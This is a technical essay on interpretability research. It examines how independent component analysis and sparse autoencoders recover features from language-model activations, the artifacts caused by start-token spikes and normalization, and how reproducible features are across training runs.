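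Normalization divides each vector by its length but preserves its direction, so it weakens a start-token spike without removing it. A normalized start token has a value of about 1 along the spike direction. If the other tokens are spread evenly over all directions, their values along the spike direction have a variance of 1/d in d dimensions. For GPT-2 Small and passages of 1,024 tokens, the spike contributes about 0.00098 to the variance and the other tokens about 0.0013. The spike therefore accounts for 43 percent of the variance, and the excess kurtosis is about 0.43² × 1,019, or 190. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the other tokens vary less along any one direction, and the same calculation gives about 490.

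Normalization also made FastICA more likely to converge. The algorithm normally accepts a result only when every component changes by less than a small threshold between iterations. Liu and Han added a fallback that accepts a layer if the 95th percentile of the changes is below the threshold, and marks the components still above it as unstable. In GPT-2 Small, this allows up to 38 unstable components out of 768. If a layer still fails, the program halves the number of components and tries again. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers met each rule.

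| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Normalized, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalized, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million tokens, normalization raised the number of layers that met the strict rule from 2 to 8, and the fallback raised it to 10. The benefit was less consistent at other sample sizes, and with 100,000 tokens normalization did not increase the number of layers that met the rule.

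Convergence is also weak evidence that components are real. Nine normalized layers converged with only 1,000 tokens, barely more than the number of dimensions. With so little data, a search can find strongly non-Gaussian directions even in pure noise. Conversely, some unstable components may lie in a nearly Gaussian part of the data, where no direction is better than another.

Normalization removes each activation's length. GPT-2 and most later models also normalize the activation before each block reads it, so the next block loses most of this information too. But length still affects how much later layers can change an activation's direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an activation of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and one of length 100 by 0.6 degrees. A search on normalized data would miss a feature that mainly affects length.

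Normalization can also turn differences in length into differences in direction if the activations have a large constant part. Suppose one coordinate is always 10, and the rest of the activation has length 10 on some tokens and 20 on others. After normalization, the constant coordinate becomes 0.71 on the shorter activations and 0.45 on the longer ones. It now varies across tokens, so ICA might return it as a feature, whereas centering before normalization would have set it to zero.

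### Real directions that are not concepts

A direction that ICA finds because of start tokens may still be important to the network. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent, while zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged. The model depends on these values but not on their small variations between texts, so they act as a constant stored on the start token.

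This constant is closely connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. With ordinary softmax, an attention head must still distribute its attention when no token is relevant, and it can use the start token for this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the matrices that compute queries, values and MLP inputs are less sensitive to almost all massive coordinates than to almost all others. The difference was much smaller for the matrix that computes keys, which help determine how much attention a token receives. We would expect this if the spikes mainly help to attract attention.

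Researchers disagree about whether networks need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with a second normalization step at the end of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 and predictions improved slightly, but attention sinks remained almost as common. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports suppressing massive activations without removing the sinks, but argues that these activations normally help keep training stable by absorbing large gradients that the sinks create.

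In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether the spikes arise because the residual stream serves as both working memory and output. Vemula gave models a separate, protected stream for the output, but start-token outliers appeared there too. This is better evidence that training tends to produce such outliers than that models need them. In the same experiments, a model with normalized queries and keys had much weaker start-token outliers and predicted about equally well. Still, a trained network can depend on a spike even if we could train another without one.

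Outlier dimensions in the last layer often have a different function. Macocco and colleagues set them to zero and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
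| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 inputs and "a" for another 5,015. So in most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent words, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. In Gemma and OPT, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the prediction largely cancel out.

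Setting a dimension to zero removes both its constant part and its variation, but ICA can find only the variation. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how important an ICA component along such a dimension would be. Macocco and colleagues also found that the values of many outlier dimensions rise or fall with the frequency of the predicted word, so at least some of the variation carries information.

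Neither function is a concept in the usual sense. Almost any token can produce the start-token spike, so the highest-scoring tokens would be whatever words begin the documents. Someone labelling the component from these examples might call it "titles" or "capitalized words", which would describe the sampled text rather than the network.

### Dropping tokens and refitting

The simplest precaution is to leave start tokens out of the sample but keep them in the model's input. Without a start token, the first token of the text would probably have a spike instead. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, which documents a later release of Liu and Han's components, describes this approach. The program puts a start token before each document, excludes it from the million tokens used for fitting, and still normalizes the activations.

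Dropping start tokens isn't enough for every model. Llama 2 7B also has massive activations on the first period or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B has them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

Trimming works even if we don't know which tokens are unusual. For each component, we remove the 0.1 percent of tokens with the most extreme scores and recalculate the kurtosis. This would completely remove a spike that occurs on one token in 1,024. A feature that is on for 1 percent of tokens would still be on for 0.9 percent, and its excess kurtosis would rise from 95 to 106. Trimming lowers the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian to about −0.09, so the trimmed components should be compared with random directions trimmed in the same way.

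Trimming also removes a real feature that is on for one token in 2,000, so a sharp fall in kurtosis is a reason to look at the removed tokens but doesn't prove that the feature is false. The component is probably a spike if those tokens come from the same position in many different documents, but it may be a rare feature if they share a meaning and occur at many positions.

To check whether differences in length are inflating the scores, we can remove the longest activations instead. In the earlier example, removing the longest 1 percent would lower the excess kurtosis in every direction from 73.5 to 0.

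We can recalculate the scores to see which tokens made a direction stand out, but to learn whether the search would have found it without them, we have to repeat the whole fit on the remaining tokens. This includes recomputing the mean and the whitening, since a few start tokens may have determined most of the covariance. We can then match old and new components by the correlation of their scores on the tokens that both fits used. A component with a close match did not depend on the removed tokens.

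Changing the passage length helps distinguish spikes from rare features. If we divide the same text into passages of 256 tokens instead of 1,024, the excess kurtosis of a pure start-token spike falls from 1,019 to 251, because start tokens become four times as common. The excess kurtosis of a rare-word feature should hardly change.

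## What has independent component analysis found in language models?

Researchers tried ICA on word embeddings before they used it on the layers of language models. Methods such as word2vec and fastText give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. These vectors aren't the activations of a deep network, but their individual coordinates also rarely mean anything.

### Shared axes in word embeddings

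Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA on 300-dimensional word vectors. Many components had a recognizable subject, and a typical word had large values on only a few of them. "Ferrari" scored highly on one component for cars and another for Italian things.

They then ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Only afterwards did they use translations, to pair components across languages by correlation. Components for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. Principal components matched much less well. The same method also matched fastText components with those of five image models and of BERT, a Google language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence.

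This is better evidence than a list of plausible labels, because a direction that fits one odd English word should have no counterpart in Hindi. But the published comparisons show only the 100 best-matching axes. The comparison with images is also weakened by its reference model, which was trained on pictures paired with text, so some agreement with word vectors was built in. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) later checked the correspondence between languages with statistical tests. Even a firm correspondence may reflect what people write about more than how models work, since people write about food and ships in every language.

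The components aren't independent either. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, mapped the dependencies that remain between them. Comon's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the components are the true sources of the data.

### Finding the intruder

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, Musil and Mareček (2022) measured whether people could make sense of the components. They computed 512 components from word2vec vectors trained mostly on news. For each end of each component, annotators saw the four most extreme words and one word from another component, and had to pick out this intruder. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Musil and Mareček also gave similar tests to two OpenAI models.

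| Who picked the intruder | Original word2vec coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

Most components had a clear meaning at only one end, which helps explain why the ICA score was only 42 percent. We can estimate how many ends were readable by assuming that people always solved those and guessed on the rest. If f is the readable fraction, the expected score is f + 0.2(1 − f). The ICA score gives f = 0.27, or about 276 of the 1,024 ends, and the word2vec score gives about 141. By this estimate, ICA roughly doubled the number of readable ends, to a total equal to one for just over half of its components.

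Some components mainly reflected the choice of text. One grouped the surnames of famous people called David, which is understandable in a corpus of news articles but unlikely to be a basic unit of meaning.

In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) used ICA on 25 current models that turn whole texts into vectors. They fitted 32 components to pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, and measured whether the difference within a pair was concentrated in a few components. The rank correlation between this concentration and the models' benchmark scores was 0.81 on one question-answering dataset but only 0.18 on a summarization dataset.

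In preliminary experiments, larger numbers of components gave no clear concentration or failed to converge. Myntti and colleagues attribute this to small, uniform datasets. The summarization dataset has 80 pairs, or 160 texts. By the earlier estimate of d²/n, a direction aimed at one text in Gaussian data of that size would have an excess kurtosis of 32²/160 = 6.4, even with only 32 dimensions.

### ICA as a rival to sparse autoencoders

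In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared ICA with SAEs on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. They automatically scored 150 directions from each method. GPT-4 read passages that activated a direction and wrote a description, which GPT-3.5 used to predict the direction's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

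SAE features scored highest overall, and ICA was the best of the alternatives, ahead of PCA, random directions and the original coordinates. The SAE's advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 it scored about as well as ICA, and in the final layer it offered little improvement. An ICA component is nonzero on almost every token, whereas an SAE feature is usually off, which might make the SAE feature easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by counting only the few strongest ICA components at each token, but this explained only a small part of the gap.

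They also asked whether features with higher kurtosis were easier to interpret. The appendix text gives a correlation of 0.24 between kurtosis and interpretability score, but the accompanying table gives 0.15, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The 0.15 figure is safer to cite because the table specifies which layers and dictionary sizes it covers. Either way, kurtosis would account for little of the variation in scores, between 2 and 6 percent (the squares of the two correlations).

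That relationship is weak, but all the features in this calculation came from SAEs, which already favour heavy tails. A sample that included ordinary directions might show a stronger relationship, and ICA's advantage over random directions is some evidence for this.

### The kurtosis results of ICA Lens

Liu and Han argue that researchers had underrated ICA because standard software works poorly on transformer activations. They normalized the activations, used a looser convergence rule, and fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they used a million activations from random positions in 10,000 documents sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

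They then compared the excess kurtosis of ICA directions, the dictionary directions of public SAEs and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, excess kurtosis was highest for the ICA directions, followed by the SAE directions, and was near zero for the random directions. ICA was bound to do well on this test, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions and the test used text from the same documents.

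The gap between ICA and the SAEs is weak evidence about which features are more selective, because Liu and Han used projection vectors for ICA but dictionary columns for the SAEs. An SAE detects its features with its encoder, which they left out of the test.

Comparing ICA's directions with random ones is also a weak test. It shows that ICA's directions are unusual, but not that ICA would fail to find such directions in data without features. The earlier calculation partly fills this gap for GPT-2. In it, a direction aimed at the longest of a million Gaussian samples had an excess kurtosis of 0.94. Of the 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han later sampled for labelling, 49 have an excess kurtosis of at least 3, and the median is about 24. Overfitting to Gaussian noise can't explain values this high. For Gemma 2 2B, which has three times as many dimensions, a direction aimed at even a typical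 Gaussian sample reaches 5.3, and 7 of the 50 sampled components fall below that.

### What annotators made of 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, leaving out any that had not converged. An annotator studied the strongest examples of each component, wrote a label and tested it on new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not.

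| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. One test used a component labeled "Gaming language" in layer 10 of GPT-2. In a sentence about a video game whose healers "get overwhelmed by the damage", it scored 16.4 at the word "by", higher than any other component. In a matching sentence about a manager who doesn't delegate, it scored −0.3 at the same word and ranked 471st, so it was responding to the context and not to the word.

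A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels. This audit supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6. But the second expert had seen the first expert's labels, so the audit doesn't show that two people would independently choose the same description. It also counted some substantial corrections as support. For example, one component's label changed from "Scientific research, Citation" to "scientific reference-title final period". The component scored −16.0 on a formatted reference to a well-known AI paper but only 0.1 on an ordinary sentence about the same paper, so it tracks a punctuation mark in bibliographies rather than scientific content.

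The paper describes the annotators only as experts. More importantly, they didn't label random directions, principal components or SAE features under the same rules. A patient annotator who can keep revising might find labels for many arbitrary directions, and without a comparison we can't say how many. Musil and Mareček's intruder test included the original word2vec coordinates as a comparison, and people scored well above chance on those too.

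Still, Liu and Han published the excess kurtosis of every component they sampled, so we can check the audit internally by sorting its labels by kurtosis.

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium or low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 | 140 | 126 | 12 | 2 |

The annotators mostly failed to interpret components that were nearly Gaussian, which suggests that they weren't just inventing a meaning for every component. The theory also predicts this, since the directions ICA finds in a Gaussian part of the data are arbitrary.

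### How much of a component does its label describe?

A label based on the highest scores may cover only a small part of what a component does. For a rough estimate, suppose that an on/off feature is on for a small fraction p of tokens and supplies a share q of the component's variance, while the rest is Gaussian. When the feature is on, the component's score is about √(q/p) standard deviations. Its excess kurtosis is about q²/p. Dividing the kurtosis by the squared score leaves

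q ≈ excess kurtosis / score²

A component in GPT-2's first layer, labelled "After", has an excess kurtosis of 298, and its value was about 22.6 in magnitude on two test sentences containing that word. This gives q = 298/22.6² ≈ 0.58, so the word "after" would account for a little over half of the component's variance.

The gaming component has an excess kurtosis of 31 and scored 16.4 and 21.5 on its two test sentences, which gives a share of only 7 to 12 percent. Ordinary writing about games probably scores lower than these sentences, in which case the true share is larger. But someone who treated every positive score as a sign of gaming language would usually be wrong. Superposition would produce a share of roughly this size. In the earlier example with 6,144 features, the limit for an average feature was an eighth.

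### High kurtosis and local features

Of the 150 components, 98 responded mainly to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs. They collected the tokens where the component scored at least half of its maximum, usually about 20 tokens. For each one, they gave the model only that token, then added the preceding tokens one at a time, up to 11 tokens in total. They recorded the shortest text for which the component was again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign. They called the average of these lengths the component's effective receptive field.

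Most components in the early layers had short receptive fields, and later layers had more components that needed a longer context. Components that needed at least 11 tokens were often most common in the middle layers. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to have shorter receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

Cunningham and colleagues may have found a link between kurtosis and interpretability because components that fire on one word tend to have high kurtosis, and the pattern is obvious from their top examples. Kurtosis may partly measure how local a feature is, and so how easy it is to label. In the GPT-2 sample, the seven components with the highest kurtosis correspond to "after", "any", "if", "very", a closing bracket, a quotation mark and a semicolon.

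Components for broad subjects have much lower excess kurtosis than components for single words. In Gemma, the component for the word "data" has an excess kurtosis of 234, compared with 6.3 for immigration policy and 5.4 for cryptography and computer security. A cutoff of 10 would keep the "data" component and discard the other two.

Part of the correlation may come from how Liu and Han measured context. A component that normally scores 22 can lose most of its score and still rank among the top 15, while one that normally scores 6 can lose less before it drops out. Components with high kurtosis tend to have larger extreme scores, so they would seem to need less context even if they lost the same proportion of their score. The threshold is also lenient. In a test of the citation component, a sentence meant not to activate it gave it a score of −2.1 and a rank of 14, which the receptive-field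 rule would have counted as a recovery. ICA Lens' *Future projects*, a list of open questions, describes the measure as a heuristic that still needs to be compared with other recovery rules.

### Predicting topics from a few components

Liu and Han used sparse probing from SAEBench to test whether ICA components carry useful information. In one task, a simple classifier decides whether a news article belongs to a given section, such as world news. The benchmark averages each feature over the article and gives the classifier only the few features that best separate articles in that section from other articles in the training data. Liu and Han treated the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features.

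Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, an alternative to SAE training that needs less compute. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat small Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary works on its own. ICA used at most one component per dimension, while the public SAEs have many times more features.

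PCA is the most instructive comparison because ICA and PCA contain the same information when both keep all the dimensions, since each only changes the coordinates. ICA does better when a classifier uses only a few components, which means it concentrates information about a topic in fewer coordinates. This supports using non-Gaussianity rather than variance to find useful directions.

The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret, because averaging over a whole article may favor ICA. Liu and Han plotted both kinds of feature on a sentence about a visit to a bank. The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, while some ICA components rose and fell gradually across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A component that responds weakly to many words in an article can identify the article's topic well without marking any particular word precisely. Classifying articles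 with these features also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

### Overlap with SAE directions

Liu and Han also matched each ICA component to the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine. Most matches were moderate. Among the sampled components, the median cosine was 0.44 in GPT-2, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen, and the best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75.

A cosine of 0.44 is an angle of 64 degrees, which is not very close but is well above chance. The nearest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The worst matches in the sample, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.10, were no better than chance.

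A component and an SAE feature can point in different directions and still pick out the same tokens. The "After" component has a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, yet that feature was the most strongly active one on the component's top example. The nearest SAE feature to the "water" component was inactive on that component's top example, but another SAE feature with a different direction may well respond to "water". Correlating the scores of components and features over many tokens would test for such matches more directly than comparing angles does.

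Close matches between components and SAE features can help researchers correct the labels on both. One Gemma component, labelled "Female-centered narrative", was close to an SAE feature that the public database Neuronpedia described as positive affirmations and encouragement. The SAE feature had an activation of 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty. Changing the woman to a man lowered it to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games gave 40.75. Liu and Han take this as evidence of a gendered direction. But changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the pronoun did, so their label is probably incomplete as well.

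The two methods therefore recover some of the same structure, so that structure is less likely to be an artifact of either objective alone. Both may still produce the same artifacts, because both favour rare, strong events in the same kind of text.

### Later fits and what is still missing

The main results come from models with about two billion parameters or fewer. Sida Liu has since released further fits on Hugging Face, including one for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B. These aren't independent replications, and no other group appears to have repeated the audit yet. Applying the method to much larger models will require new software, because the program loads all of a layer's activations into memory at once.

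Liu also refitted the original models. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* documents a fit to about 5.5 million tokens instead of one million, with all 768 components in every layer. The extra tokens lower the false excess kurtosis of a direction aimed at one typical sample of Gaussian noise from 0.59 to 0.11. The new fit used exactly 20 iterations in each layer, and the *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* fit used exactly 50. These uniform counts suggest the program stopped after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the components had settled. Component numbers apply only to one fit, so the audit's labels don't automatically carry over to the new components.

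ICA finds at most one component per dimension. To get past this limit, Liu and Han propose fitting it separately to different kinds of text and pooling the results, since each kind may bring out different directions. This could yield more features, but the pooled list would also grow if the fits only rotated the nearly Gaussian part of the data differently. A new direction would therefore count as a feature only if it also appeared in fits to fresh samples of the same kind of text.

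## Do the same features come back on another run?

To test whether a dictionary is unique, we can train the same SAE twice on the same activations, starting from different random weights. If the data determined a single best dictionary and training always found it, both runs would return the same columns, possibly in a different order. If the runs disagree, either several dictionaries fit the data about equally well or at least one run stopped at a poor solution. We can't use the uniqueness theorems to determine which, because we can't check their conditions on a language model. But comparing the runs does show how much of a dictionary depends on the random starting weights.

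### Deciding whether two features match

Researchers usually compare features by the cosine between their dictionary columns, and count a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 45.6 degrees) as a match. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so features almost never match by accident. Matching features can still be quite different, though. Two columns can both match a third and be 91 degrees apart, with no resemblance to each other.

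Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether such matches are meaningful by comparing when the two features are active. The median correlation between a reproducible feature and its best match in another run was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. So columns that pass the threshold usually respond to the same tokens.

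The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which lets several features share a partner. A stricter rule pairs two features only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. It still needs a similarity threshold, because it pairs every feature even when no good match exists.

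The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can matter very little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules selected almost the same features. How reproducible the features look depends more on the number of runs in which a feature must appear. The study used 96 top-k SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at once. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. But only 52 percent of features were stable, meaning that they had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent.

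### Reported rates from 1 to 93 percent

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its dictionary column and its encoder vector both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features, while larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent.

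They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would have no match in any of the eight other runs. In fact, about 35 percent had none. So some features come back reliably and others hardly ever do, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found.

At the low end, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied three language models before and after setting some of their weights to zero. When they trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7. This range includes the unpruned models, so pruning doesn't explain the low rates. At the high end, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a rate of 93 percent for an SAE with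 only 15 features.

| Study | SAE | Distinct training tokens | What counts as coming back | Features that came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | 8 billion | Same partner by column and encoder in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, 64 active | 1 billion | A match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, 64 active | 1 billion | A match in both other runs | 64.2% |
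| Lim and colleagues | The same, 128 active | 1 billion | A match in both other runs | 55.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, 256 active | 1 billion | A match in both other runs | 3.4% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Three models, 8 features per dimension, 64 active | 1.5 million | Mutual nearest neighbours in one other run | 1.1–3.9% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the amount of data. Borobia and colleagues trained on 1.5 million distinct tokens, making about 27 to 55 passes over them. One of their models was Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, where two other studies used more text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2 percent of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues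 trained on a billion tokens and found that 56 percent of features at this layer were stable.

Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of this problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions only slightly less well than the reference did, although almost none of their features matched. They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, and both assumptions are in doubt. More data also didn't remove all the instability in the main GPT-2 set-up of Gerasimov and colleagues, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens.

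All three groups that varied the number of active features found that SAEs with more active features were less reproducible. The collapse at 256 active features in Pythia-70M has two likely causes. Only 21.4 percent of the SAE's features were active often enough to study, and about 16 percent of those were stable. The setting is also at the theoretical limit, because in the model's 512 dimensions no dictionary has a large enough spark to guarantee unique codes with more than 256 active features.

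Larger dictionaries were less reproducible in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which fits the high rate for 15 features. Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that standard SAEs, which penalize the sum of the coefficients, had 81 percent stable features and almost no unstable ones. But these SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for top-k SAEs with about as many active features.

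### When two runs share a starting point

Borobia and colleagues report that after they removed 20 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 73 to 84 percent of the original features had a match in an SAE trained on the pruned model, depending on the pruning method. Two SAEs trained on the unpruned model with different seeds shared only 2.7 percent of their features. Borobia and colleagues take this gap to confirm that their match rates show real effects of pruning, not just the variability of SAE training.

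Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so both SAEs may have started from the same random weights. If they did, many columns may have matched because training had hardly moved them. Borobia and colleagues call it counterintuitive that, after one method removed 30 percent of the weights, 76 percent of the rarest features had a match but only 15 percent of the most common ones did. Shared starting weights would also explain this result, because a top-k SAE updates a column mainly on tokens where its feature is active, so rare features would stay closest to their starting directions.

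Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier work that matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind had trained all of those SAEs with the same random seed. Comparisons between layers, models or datasets need different seeds, because a shared starting point may account for part of the agreement.

### What comes back when single features do not

An unstable feature need not be noise, because two runs may find the same region of activation space but divide it into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their columns. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.7, and did almost as well on the columns of another SAE. So unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run, even though their columns differ.

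The columns of the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59 percent of the squared length of an average vector, so the subspaces from two runs would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier is therefore better evidence of a shared region than the subspace overlap is.

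Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 features, eight of which were active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the true dictionary has a spark of at most 3, but unique codes with eight active features require a spark of at least 17. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but recovered the features in the plane only about 25 percent of the time.

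This rate is low even for arbitrary directions in a plane. At a threshold of 0.7, one random direction in the plane would match a given feature 25 percent of the time, and at least one of ten would match it 95 percent of the time. Each SAE therefore either placed very few columns in the plane or gave most of them components outside it. Different choices of axes within a shared plane can't fully explain the low rate, even in this example.

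In GPT-2, the unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings, such as "words starting with Div", more than three times as often. The unstable features also contributed much less to reconstruction, so a single SAE's most important features are more likely to be reproducible.

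Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the reproducible features alone. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that came back most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. During this training, some features drifted toward less reproducible directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction.

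### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different text

Peng and colleagues used reproducibility to test their recovery principle, which predicts that a small dictionary contains the most common true features and that larger dictionaries keep them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. These models produce one vector per text, so the results may not carry over to the activations of individual tokens.

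In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6 percent of the columns for the Google model and 69.4 percent for the other model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues instead matched features by the correlation of their activations, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. More common features were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

These results are compatible with the low rates that Paulo and Belrose found in large dictionaries. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Nearly all the common features in a large dictionary can recur across runs even if most of its columns hold rare features that change from run to run.

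In a second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different text collections, including one pair in which only one collection drew on Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 percent of the columns in two dictionaries matched, compared with at most 15 percent for PCA, whose median was 1 percent. This rules out the idea that the collections are so similar that any method would find the same directions. But PCA is easy to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate two components with nearly equal variance into each other. ICA would have been a more informative comparison.

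The third test used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. Peng and colleagues looked for the single SAE feature that best detected each category. Average accuracy at every level was highest in dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Detection of words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved. The dip disappeared when they allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries. So a parent feature that seems to have split into its children may have been lost because K, the number of active features allowed, was too low, and it may return at a higher K.

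### Networks that have learned nothing

Repeated runs on one network can't show whether its features come from training. We need a null model for that, such as the same network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated those features.

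In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

Random weights don't destroy structure that is already in the text. If the input to a layer is x = As, with independent sources s, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

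Wx = (WA)s

The sources are the same and only their directions have changed. If W is invertible, whitening removes its effect except for a rotation, so ICA will find components with exactly the same scores and kurtosis as before.

We can estimate how non-Gaussian an untrained network might look. Suppose that each word has a random embedding of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and that one word makes up 1 percent of the text. The projection onto that word's embedding is 1 when the word appears and roughly Gaussian with variance 1/768 otherwise. Its overall variance is

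0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99/768 ≈ 0.0112

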